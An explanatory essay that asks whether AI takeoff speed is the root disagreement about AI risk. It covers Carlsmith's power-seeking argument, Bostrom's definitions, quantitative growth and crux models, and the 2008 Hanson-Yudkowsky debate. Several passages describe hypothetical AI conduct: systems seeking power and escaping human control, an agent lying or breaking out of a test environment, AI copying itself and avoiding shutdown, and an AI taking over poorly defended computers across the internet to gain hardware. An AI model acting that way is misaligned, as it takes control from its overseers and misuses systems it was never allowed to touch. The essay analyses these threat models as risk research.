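# Is takeoff speed the root disagreement about AI risk? The debates of 2008, 2018 and 2021

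## Three debates and four questions called takeoff

In writing about AI risk, "takeoff" is the transition from AI of modest ability to AI far more capable than humanity. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too. Its successors would be better still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. People who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is have repeatedly ended up arguing about takeoff, and some have concluded that it is the root of their disagreement.

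The subject has since moved from speculation towards measurement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. In their scenario where AI does all of the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, provided that extra research effort kept yielding as much progress as the historical data suggest and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They call the evidence preliminary, and both conditions are large assumptions.

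### Where takeoff enters the argument for AI takeover

The fear behind the debates is that AI systems will take control away from people. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful versions of the argument while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Simplified from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, it runs like this:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at work that confers power (science, engineering, military and political strategy, persuasion) and that plan with an accurate picture of the world.
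2. Companies and governments have strong reasons to build such systems and use them.
3. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, turns out much harder than making a system that looks good enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems therefore seek power in ways nobody intended, since power helps with almost any goal.
5. People fail to stop them, and humanity permanently loses control of its future.

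In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

Takeoff speed matters most for whether people manage to stop the systems. Weak systems are easier to correct, and their misbehavior provides what Carlsmith calls "warning shots", such as an AI agent being caught lying or breaking out of a test environment. Researchers and governments can learn from the first serious warning if very capable systems arrive years later, but they mostly can't if those systems arrive within weeks. A slower takeoff also makes alignment easier in practice, because researchers have more time to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

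The argument for AI risk depends more on takeoff in some versions than in others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to an argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, its central thesis is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion. Carlsmith does not assume an explosion. He distinguishes between a takeoff that is fast, one that breaks with past trends, and one that leaves a single actor far ahead. He also separates feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research from the special case of one system rewriting itself. He thinks any of these can make an important difference, but that serious risk can arise without any of them.

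### The three debates

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, debated in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. Yudkowsky had co-founded the nonprofit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment. On 24 February 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published the essay *Takeoff speeds*, which readers debated at length in the comments on the online forum LessWrong. In the autumn of 2021 MIRI hosted a series of chatroom conversations and published them almost unedited. Yudkowsky and Christiano began theirs on 14 September. Yudkowsky first typed his reactions to the 2018 essay as he went through it, and then the two argued directly. Other sessions, which ran into late November, included researchers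 such as Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Christiano as having taken over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson.

### Bostrom's definition and its endpoints

Bostrom's book came out between the first two debates and supplied the definition that many people still start from. He measured takeoff as the time from when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence to when a machine is "strongly" superintelligent, by which he meant vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The categories reflect how much people could do in the meantime, since governments can respond over decades but hardly anyone can respond in an afternoon.

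Bostrom also offered a simple model of what sets the speed. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, gives it in her summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort should grow once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and people. It should grow much faster after what Bostrom called the crossover, when the system does most of the work of improving itself. Intelligence then grows at an increasing rate unless recalcitrance rises at least as quickly as effort. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

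Critics have objected less to the formula than to its two endpoints. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there may be no moment when one reaches "human level". "Superintelligence" can mean either outdoing any individual or outdoing everyone together. One commenter on Christiano's essay complained in 2018 that neither threshold marks anything of strategic importance. An AI might start improving itself well before it was superintelligent, and it might be superintelligent in the weaker sense without being able to overpower anyone. The matter was still unsettled in a later discussion on the same forum, under the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, where one participant called the beginning and end points "super unclear". Some people would say takeoff begins when AI doubles the speed of AI research, others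 when it multiplies that speed by ten, and some would say it ends only near the limits of intelligence.

Another difficulty is deciding what takeoff speed should measure. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, separates "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI systems improve, from "impact takeoff", how quickly their effect on some part of the world grows. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he measures the time from AI that *could readily* automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them, whether or not anyone has put it to work. The two speeds could differ widely if a company improved its systems in-house for a year before selling them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the think tank RAND (2026) likewise treat the speed of capability gain and the speed of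 transformation as separate sources of disagreement.

### How long, and how abrupt

Even when people agree on where takeoff starts and ends, they may use the word to ask any of four questions: how long it takes, whether progress jumps above its earlier trend, whether one project makes most of the gains, or whether the leader ends up able to impose its will on everyone else. The answers can be far apart, as some arithmetic shows.

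Suppose the output of AI research doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months, so they fit within that time however many there are. If output starts at 1, a smooth curve that matches these doublings is 24/(24 − *t*), where *t* is the time in months. The right-hand column below shows two projects on this curve, one a month behind the other.

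| Months since the start | Output of the leading project | Leader's output relative to a rival one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.08 |
| 18 | 4 | 1.17 |
| 21 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 1.67 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 2.33 |
| 23.6 | 64 | 3.67 |

Output on this curve rises continuously, passing through every intermediate level, but the whole series takes two years, and most of the growth comes in the last few months. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which you wouldn't want to ski down even though it is continuous, in the sense that no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

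The series also shows why the vague endpoints matter. Suppose two people measure the same events and both stop the clock when output reaches 64. One who starts at the beginning will report a takeoff of nearly two years, while one who starts when output reaches 8, because they think AI research only became impressive then, will report about eleven weeks.

A curve like this needs a mechanism, and the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supplied one in 1985. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains it. Let AI systems do all the research that doubles the speed of computers, and let those AI systems run on the computers. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. With a first wait of two years, the waits are 2, 1, ½ and so on, and they sum to four years. In the notation Ord takes from economics, with *A* for AI capability,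 growth follows

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *k* is a constant and *r* measures how strongly present capability feeds further growth. At *r* = 1 growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. Above 1 the doubling time shrinks, and the curve heads for infinity at a definite date. The 12-6-3 series is the case *r* = 2.

Nobody in the field seems to expect growth to reach infinity. Capability may run into a ceiling, and Ord adds a less familiar reason, which is that each AI system takes some time to help build a better one. He calls this the generation time. Unless it shrinks towards zero fast enough, growth can be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more, which gives a plausible minimum. If no doubling can take less than three months, the doubling times become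 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on, and output reaches about a thousand times its starting level after 42 months instead of just under 24. Growth is then ordinary exponential growth, though the difference might matter little to people living through it.

A takeoff can also be discontinuous but slow. Suppose ability in some field doubles every ten years, until a laboratory finds a trick that doubles it overnight, and then the old pace resumes. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue, reproduces Katja Grace's proposed standard for a large discontinuity, which is that a particular advance pushes some measure well above the extrapolated trend. The size of the jump is the number of years of earlier progress it was worth. The trick meets this standard, with a jump worth ten years, but a thousandfold improvement over the original level is still ninety years away.

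The example depends on progress having been slow before the jump. If ability had been doubling every year, a jump worth ten years of progress would multiply it by about a thousand overnight, and might take it all the way from human level to something far beyond. So we can infer how long takeoff lasts from a discontinuity only if we also have a view about how far ability has to rise.

Judging whether something is a jump also means deciding which trend to extend. A forecaster who watched the first year of the 12-6-3 series and expected one doubling a year would find output, near the end, about four years ahead of schedule, while one who had noticed the doublings getting shorter would not be surprised. Barnett raises the same problem with the industrial revolution, where extending the technological progress of 1700 to 1800 would have given the wrong answer for 1800 to 1900. The 12-6-3 series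 still doesn't count as a discontinuity in Grace's sense, because no single advance produces the surprise, though it may feel like one to anyone who expected one doubling a year.

Takeoff speed can also be measured in either calendar months or economic doublings, and each doubling takes fewer months as growth accelerates. Christiano's 2018 definition uses doublings of world output, and counts takeoff as slow if a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling starts. Since his essay, "slow" (or "soft") takeoff has mostly meant that weaker AI transforms the world before stronger AI arrives, and "fast" (or "hard") takeoff has mostly meant that the transition to stronger AI is too quick or abrupt for this to happen.

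A "slow" takeoff in this sense can be very quick in calendar time. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, recalled hearing Christiano describe the future as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the industrial revolution lasted about 150 years, that would mean 1.5 to 15 years. According to the forum post that criticizes the word, a smooth takeoff might also come sooner than an abrupt one, because AI that is already useful speeds up work on the next AI.

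### Who gains, and by how much

The length and smoothness of a takeoff don't determine who benefits from it. Locality is the degree to which one project, rather than the whole economy, makes the gains. Hanson, who would call locality the sticking point between himself and Yudkowsky, describes a takeoff that is fast by almost any standard but has very little locality. He thinks machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, with the gains spread over a great many firms and machines. A takeoff could also be slow and highly local, with a single company making most of the progress in AI over thirty years.

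Making most of the gains is also not the same as having a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else. A company could account for nine tenths of all progress and still face governments with nuclear weapons. Conversely, a project might win a decisive advantage while producing only a small part of the world's innovations. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) sketches a model in which every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets then has the best technology, even though its rivals together discover more, because the rivals don't share their secrets with one another.

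Kokotajlo suggested that several times in the last three centuries, a leading state has been strong enough to conquer the entire world of thirty years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial revolution, a three-year lead equals 30 to 300 years at the old pace. As evidence that a project could keep a lead that long, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be *able* to take over the world even in Christiano's smooth scenario. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. He said so in his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he advised against including the post in LessWrong's review of that year's writing. The 30% estimate therefore deserves little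 weight, but the distinction still holds, because it requires only that a project could lead by a wide margin without having out-innovated the rest of the world.

The right-hand column of the table shows the same effect on a small scale. A month's lead puts the leader ahead by 8% after one year and by a factor of more than three near the end, with no jump anywhere. The calculation keeps the rival exactly a month behind. Leaks, espionage or copying would shrink the gap, and a leader that kept its methods secret might widen it.

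A discontinuity can also produce a lead more directly. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield observe that if one company makes a sudden leap, the next best system is years behind at the earlier rate of progress. Their example is a company that acquires tools for cyber attack and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. Such a company would have little need for customers and could perhaps ignore the courts, so market pressure and liability law would do little to keep it careful. The lead lasts only if the leap stays with one company. If the method behind it fits in a two-page paper that a rival reads the same week, there has been a discontinuity but no company has a lasting lead.

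A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay tried to separate two questions that relate more directly to risk. The first is how much of a lead a team needs for a decisive strategic advantage, and the second is how much time people will have to solve the hard problems of alignment. Each can be answered in calendar time or in economic doublings. The commenter imagined Alice, who expects growth to accelerate, large AI projects to have an edge over small ones, and AI systems to be fairly easy to keep under control. Measured in months, her view is "fast" on both questions. Measured in doublings, it is still "fast" on the lead, because she expects the first mover to win, but "slow" on alignment, because she expects a great deal of useful work to get done before the deadline. A reply agreed with the split and added that the alignment question is really several questions, because the answer depends on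 which event the time is counted from and which task people must finish.

Alice is hard to sort into either of two camps. If asked whether she believes in a fast takeoff, she could honestly answer yes or no, and a listener couldn't tell from either answer that she thinks alignment is manageable.

### Years of technology per year

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the 2021 conversations, has suggested a measure that avoids the terms "human level" and "superintelligence". She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress those fields would make in each calendar year, where a year of progress is the average that people have made annually over the past twenty years or so.

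Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI poses an existential risk would give a low number. On their view, automation might speed research up modestly or only keep it from stagnating. On what she calls the slow view, AI still improves AI in an accelerating loop, but the loop has to include factories, chips and robots. The physical world therefore starts changing faster before AI can do all the science, and it becomes unrecognisable within years. On the fast view, improvements in software alone make AI vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Inventions that would have taken people centuries then arrive in months, weeks or days.

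Multiplying a lead in time by the rate of technological progress gives the lead in technology. If fields make two years' worth of progress per calendar year, a rival six months behind is missing a year's worth of technology. If they make four hundred years' worth, the same rival is two centuries behind, and the leader very probably has a decisive strategic advantage. Partly for this reason, Cotra thinks disagreement about this rate underlies most of the dispute about AI risk.

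It also shows how a single takeoff can look smooth to one observer and abrupt to another. Cotra notes that on the fast view, a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would climb quickly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while a graph of physical technology over the same years would stay nearly flat and then shoot upwards. An engineer at an AI company and a newspaper reader who follows batteries could disagree about whether there had been a discontinuity, though each would be right about the technology they had been watching.

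The number doesn't measure locality, since four hundred years of progress per year might occur in one laboratory or across the whole world economy. It could also miss a danger that needs no new hardware. Carlsmith lists persuasion and political strategy among the abilities that confer power, and an AI system might use them to gain control of a government in a year when batteries improved at the usual rate.

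## How to tell whether one question lies at the root of a disagreement

Cotra suspects that one number underlies most of the dispute about AI risk. This is a claim about how people's beliefs depend on one another. People in the field usually discuss such claims using terms from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. In CFAR's terms, belief B is a crux for belief A if changing your mind about B would change your mind about A.

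### Cruxes and double cruxes

CFAR's example is school uniforms. Suppose you think pupils should wear them because they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. If you would stop supporting uniforms if you learned they had no such effect, your crux is whether they have it. Suppose a friend opposes uniforms because she thinks the effect is wishful thinking, but would support them if she learned it was real. You and she have a double crux, which is a crux that both sides share and disagree about.

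To find a shared crux, two people first work out exactly what they disagree about, which may be only a matter of degree, such as 60% confidence against 90%. Each then lists their own cruxes, and they compare lists. If a shared crux is too vague to investigate, they look for a crux of the crux, and continue until they reach something they could research or test. In *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts the process as a success when both people accept the same if-then statements. For instance, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't otherwise, but still disagree about whether uniforms prevent it.

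Many beliefs have no single crux. Someone might favour higher taxes for eight separate reasons, any five of which would be enough. CFAR calls such reasons "co-cruxes" and advises people who have them just to say so and move on. A crux can also be one-sided, meaning that it would change your mind but not your friend's.

Nobody seems to have established how well double crux works. Sabien mentions "some preliminary success" but says it "has yet to receive formal study". At CFAR workshops, 49% of 124 participants said they had found a double crux in a practice conversation of about 20 minutes, but they chose their own topics and there was no comparison group. *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposed a procedure for a proper trial, but it's unclear whether anyone carried it out. According to *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, the technique was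 hard to practise and had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR.

The closest evidence comes from adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree investigate a question together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had tried this. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that no one's had, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated".

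In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the eight weeks the participants spent looking for cruxes, mostly questions that events would settle by 2030. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarise each other's case well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for how far apart they stayed.

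People may also be wrong about what their own cruxes are. The best measurements of this are of language models. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which their own forecasts of an event would differ, then generated many forecasts and compared them. The named questions matched the actual points of difference less often than a random shuffle would have. People may know their own reasoning better than this, but a debater's stated crux is still worth checking against their other beliefs.

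### Three tests

A belief can be a crux for somebody and still account for very little of a disagreement. Three tests help to establish whether it is the root:

1. Would changing this belief alone change the conclusion?
2. How much of the gap between the sides would agreement on it remove?
3. Does it rest on a deeper belief that does the real work?

To apply them to takeoff, we can split a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe into parts:

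Risk = P(fast) × risk if fast + P(slow) × risk if slow

P(fast) is the probability of a fast takeoff, and P(slow) is 1 − P(fast). "Risk if fast" and "risk if slow" are the probabilities of catastrophe given each kind of takeoff. Two people can therefore disagree about the total risk because they disagree about how likely each kind of takeoff is, how dangerous each would be, or both.

### When agreement on takeoff closes the whole gap

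Suppose A and B both put the risk at 0.9 if takeoff is fast and 0.1 if it is slow. A thinks a fast takeoff has a probability of 0.8, and B thinks 0.1. Their totals are:

A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

B: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If A adopts B's view of takeoff, A's total falls from 0.74 to 0.18, and if B adopts A's view, B's total rises from 0.18 to 0.74. Either change closes the whole gap of 0.56 and changes that person's mind about whether catastrophe is more likely than not. Takeoff is therefore a double crux here, and it's also the root disagreement unless their difference over takeoff comes from some deeper belief.

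Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to reduce their disagreement much, since otherwise they would already disagree less. That may be true of most real disputes, but it isn't logically necessary. A and B disagree a lot, and the answer to a single question would bring them together, but they still disagree because neither has seen a takeoff yet.

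### When it closes only part of it

Now let A and B disagree about the conditional risks as well. A puts the risk at 0.9 if takeoff is fast and 0.7 if it is slow, while B puts it at 0.5 and 0.1. Their probabilities of a fast takeoff are still 0.8 and 0.1. The totals are now:

A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

B: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

These people sound much like the previous pair. One expects a fast takeoff and probable catastrophe, the other a slow takeoff and probable survival, and both think a fast takeoff is the more dangerous kind. They might well conclude that takeoff is what divides them. But agreeing about it leaves most of the gap in place:

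| Probability of fast takeoff | A's risk | B's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Both use B's (0.1) | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Both use the midpoint (0.45) | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Both use A's (0.8) | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

If A adopts B's probability of a fast takeoff, the gap between their risk estimates shrinks by 19%. If B adopts A's, it shrinks by 39%. The effect depends on how much more dangerous the person changing their mind thinks a fast takeoff is than a slow one. A puts the risk 0.2 higher under a fast takeoff, so a shift of 0.7 in P(fast) moves A's total by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. B puts it 0.4 higher, so the same shift moves B's total by 0.28.

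The order in which they settle things matters for the same reason. Suppose B comes to accept A's whole view in two steps. If B accepts A's P(fast) first, that closes 0.28 of the gap, and accepting A's conditional risks closes the remaining 0.44. If B accepts the conditional risks first, B's total rises from 0.14 to 0.72, and accepting A's P(fast) closes the last 0.14. B's starting and final opinions are the same in both cases, but accepting A's P(fast) closes twice as much of the gap when it comes first. The share of the gap due to takeoff therefore has no single correct value, but it is less than half in either order, so takeoff isn't the root of the disagreement.

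Takeoff speed isn't even a crux for A or B if the question is whether catastrophe is more likely than not. A would put the risk at 0.7 even if certain of a slow takeoff, and B would put it at 0.5 even if certain of a fast one. Another quick check doesn't require conditional risks. If you would give up a conclusion entirely on learning that some belief was false, you can't consistently be more confident of the conclusion than of the belief. A gives catastrophe a probability of 0.86 and a fast takeoff only 0.8, so some of the risk A sees must come from slow takeoffs.

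We can also use the figures in the table to work out how far apart A and B should expect to be once takeoff has begun and they can see whether it is fast or slow. If it's fast, their estimates will be 0.9 and 0.5, a gap of 0.4. If it's slow, they will be 0.7 and 0.1, a gap of 0.6. The expected gap is 0.44 using A's probabilities of fast and slow takeoff and 0.58 using B's, so B expects more of the disagreement to remain than A does.

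Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure of this kind on their real participants. One of their best cruxes was whether, by 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar body would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. As future work, they also proposed calculating how far one group would move if it adopted the other's probability for a crux, as A does when borrowing B's P(fast).

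A large change of mind can look small in percentage points, though. The study illustrates a fairly strong crux for a sceptic with someone who puts the risk at 1% but would raise it to 3.37% if a particular event happened. That person's estimate would more than triple, but a 24-point gap would narrow by only about 2.4 points.

### Important questions that don't divide people

A question can matter a lot to both sides without explaining why they disagree. Suppose A and B both give a fast takeoff a probability of 0.5. A puts the risk at 0.9 if takeoff is fast and 0.5 if it's slow, while B puts it at 0.5 if fast and 0.1 if slow. Learning which kind of takeoff is coming would move both estimates by 0.2 in the same direction, so they would still be 0.4 apart.

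This limits what we can learn from measures of how informative a question is. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux's value as the amount by which its answer should, on average, reduce uncertainty about some larger event, and estimates it from how far prediction-market prices move when the answer comes in. It found that even the best language models were only slightly better at proposing such questions than a baseline that picked moments at random. The measure is useful for deciding what to find out, but it applies to one body of opinion at a time. A question could score very highly for both A and B and leave the gap between them unchanged.

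Agreeing about takeoff speed can even widen the gap between two people's estimates of total risk. Suppose A puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 0.1, and the risk at 0.9 if takeoff is fast and 0.5 if it is slow. B puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 0.8, and the risk at 0.6 if takeoff is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Their totals are 0.54 and 0.52, so they seem to agree. If either adopts the other's probability of a fast takeoff, their totals end up 0.3 apart, because their disagreement about takeoff speed had been offsetting their disagreement about how dangerous each kind of takeoff is.

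### Deeper beliefs

All of these calculations change one belief and hold the others fixed, but a reason to change one belief may also bear on others. Suppose the A who puts the risk at 0.9 given a fast takeoff and 0.7 given a slow one learns that a shortage of chip factories will slow any takeoff down. P(fast) drops to 0.1, but A has no new reason to think alignment is easier, so the total risk falls only to 0.72. Suppose instead that A gives up a belief about the nature of intelligence that was a reason to expect both a fast takeoff and great difficulty with alignment. Then P(fast) and both conditional risks drop, and if they fall to B's figures, the whole gap closes. An onlooker would think A and B had settled their differences by agreeing about takeoff, when most of the change came from A's giving up the belief about intelligence.

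One way to tell these situations apart is to imagine A changing their mind about takeoff for an unrelated reason, such as the chip factories, and see how much of the effect remains. A crux can still rest on a deeper belief, as nearly every belief does. If A's deeper belief affects their estimate of the risk only by making a fast takeoff seem more or less likely, agreement on takeoff closes the same share of the gap however A and B reach it, though they may have to argue about the deeper belief to get there. If the deeper belief also affects the estimate by another route, that share can depend on how they reach agreement.

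Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of deeper beliefs among their participants. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Any of these attitudes could affect both how fast someone expects takeoff to be and how dangerous they think it is. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on how Lex Fridman's podcast guests discuss AI, also traces differences over existential risk to a more general premise about how much of a complex system's behaviour is designed and how much emerges by itself.

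One of the most informative questions in the 2023 study was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds about AI risk. That is a crux in the ordinary sense, because the answer would change participants' views. But Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take a shift among people they trusted as a sign of surprising new evidence. That evidence would then be the real reason participants changed their minds, and their peers' opinions would only indicate that it existed.

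### Deciding what to do

CFAR advises people to argue about actions where they can, because it's easier to settle whether "we should do X before Y" than whether X is better than Y. Moving the argument to actions can change which beliefs are cruxes. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance call for the same policy response, since both are "too damn high". For someone who thinks this way, a belief that lowered their estimate from 25% to 1% would be a crux about how likely catastrophe is, but it wouldn't change their view of what governments should do.

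Takeoff speed can also be a crux for what to do without being a crux for how likely catastrophe is. Suppose A and B jointly control a research fund and agree that the risk of catastrophe is 0.3 whether takeoff is fast or slow. Spending the fund on alignment now would cut the risk by 0.04 in either case. Holding it until the first serious warning shots would cut the risk by 0.10 in a slow takeoff, because researchers would understand the problem better by then, but by nothing in a fast one, because there would be no time to spend it. A thinks the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.8, so A expects waiting to cut the risk by only 0.02 and wants to spend the money now. B thinks the probability is 0.1, so B expects waiting to cut the risk by 0.09 and wants to hold the money.

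## 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one AI project could outrun the world

The 2008 debate began on 12 November, when Hanson asked readers of *Overcoming Bias* to imagine that they were venture capitalists and that an invented company, UberTool, had sent them a business plan. UberTool has chosen a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to use them to make better tools, use those to make still better ones, and keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, which would amount to taking over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

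Hanson thought Yudkowsky was asking people to believe in a version of UberTool whose tools are minds. Yudkowsky expected that at some point a single AI would start improving itself and, within weeks or even hours, become far more capable than anything else. He called this "foom". The two argued about it for roughly a month, with a few guest posts, and MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

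### Why Engelbart never pulled ahead

The nearest thing to UberTool that Hanson could find was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would speed up their own improvement, and he spent years on the project with a skilled team. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. But the tools didn't make the team unusually productive, even at improving the tools themselves. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

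Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. He argued that useful tools depend on the main ideas and also on "thousands of small insights" that build up among a large community of makers and users. A small team can't produce all of these insights. They also tend to leak, so a team that gets ahead soon has rivals using the same ones.

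Hanson listed more general factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next one easier, and smaller if firms share standards, buy parts from one another or can see what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought Engelbart had fallen short on this last factor, because his team's inventions helped it only a little in designing the next ones and the people using them had the same brains as before.

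One team running out of money is weak evidence about what self-improving tools can do in general, but it is better evidence for Hanson's narrower point that having the big ideas early doesn't guarantee a lead.

### Three jumps in growth

Hanson's other evidence came from the long history of economic growth. He counted three lasting jumps in the growth rate, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would make it double every few weeks or months. Hanson thought we should watch for one in the next century. It would take several years and leave growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. He expected it to come from "ems" (emulations), software copies of particular human brains. An em could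 do a person's job, and making another would cost little more than the computer to run it on.

Hanson also thought the gains had become less concentrated over time. The form of life we belong to seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas many groups shared the gains from farming and industry. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, so he expected the next jump to be worldwide, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest.

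An economy that doubled every month would be about 17 million times larger after two years. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of foom objected to its speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local.

### Chimpanzees, and a loop that history lacks

Yudkowsky preferred the evolution of human intelligence as a precedent. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, by his figure, and have brains about a quarter the size of ours with much the same layout. Yet humans have built a technological civilisation, and chimpanzees can't even understand that Paris is the capital of France.

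Yudkowsky argued that natural selection searches blindly among small changes to what already exists, and works at a roughly constant rate. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last, the step from chimpanzee to human should have taken vastly more time, genes or brain tissue than earlier steps. It took about five million years and a brain a few times larger. He concluded that returns to better brain design had not diminished, at least up to the human level. He also suggested, but only lightly, that general intelligence has a threshold at which a few last changes turn a fairly good mind into an enormously better one. He was cautious because five million years is long enough for a great many small adaptations.

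Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. The comparison is also hard to interpret, because much of the difference between a modern adult and a chimpanzee comes from what other people have taught the adult.

Yudkowsky put more weight on a feedback loop that he thought history had so far lacked, and he explained it with bonds. If you own a bond that pays $10 a year and spend the payments, your total earnings rise by $10 every year. If you use the payments to buy more bonds, your earnings grow exponentially, even though the bonds are no better than before. Human knowledge has likewise grown roughly exponentially, or a little faster, while human brains have stayed about the same. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could install it in itself and use its better memory in all its later work, including the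 search for the next improvement. Yudkowsky argued that if progress was already exponential with fixed brains, it should be faster than exponential once the brains improve too.

Yudkowsky expected most self-modifying programs to stop improving. A compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, can optimise its own code once and gain perhaps 50% in speed, but it never improves itself again. Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, rewrote some of its own rules of thumb and got better for a while, then ran out of improvements. Yudkowsky thought an AI was very unlikely to improve steadily at a pace people could follow, because that would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He called this the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

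Extra hardware could tip an AI from one outcome to the other. Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more, and each improvement applies to far more hardware. He compared this to a pile of uranium that is too small to sustain a chain reaction until somebody adds more.

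### A world that runs on its own chips

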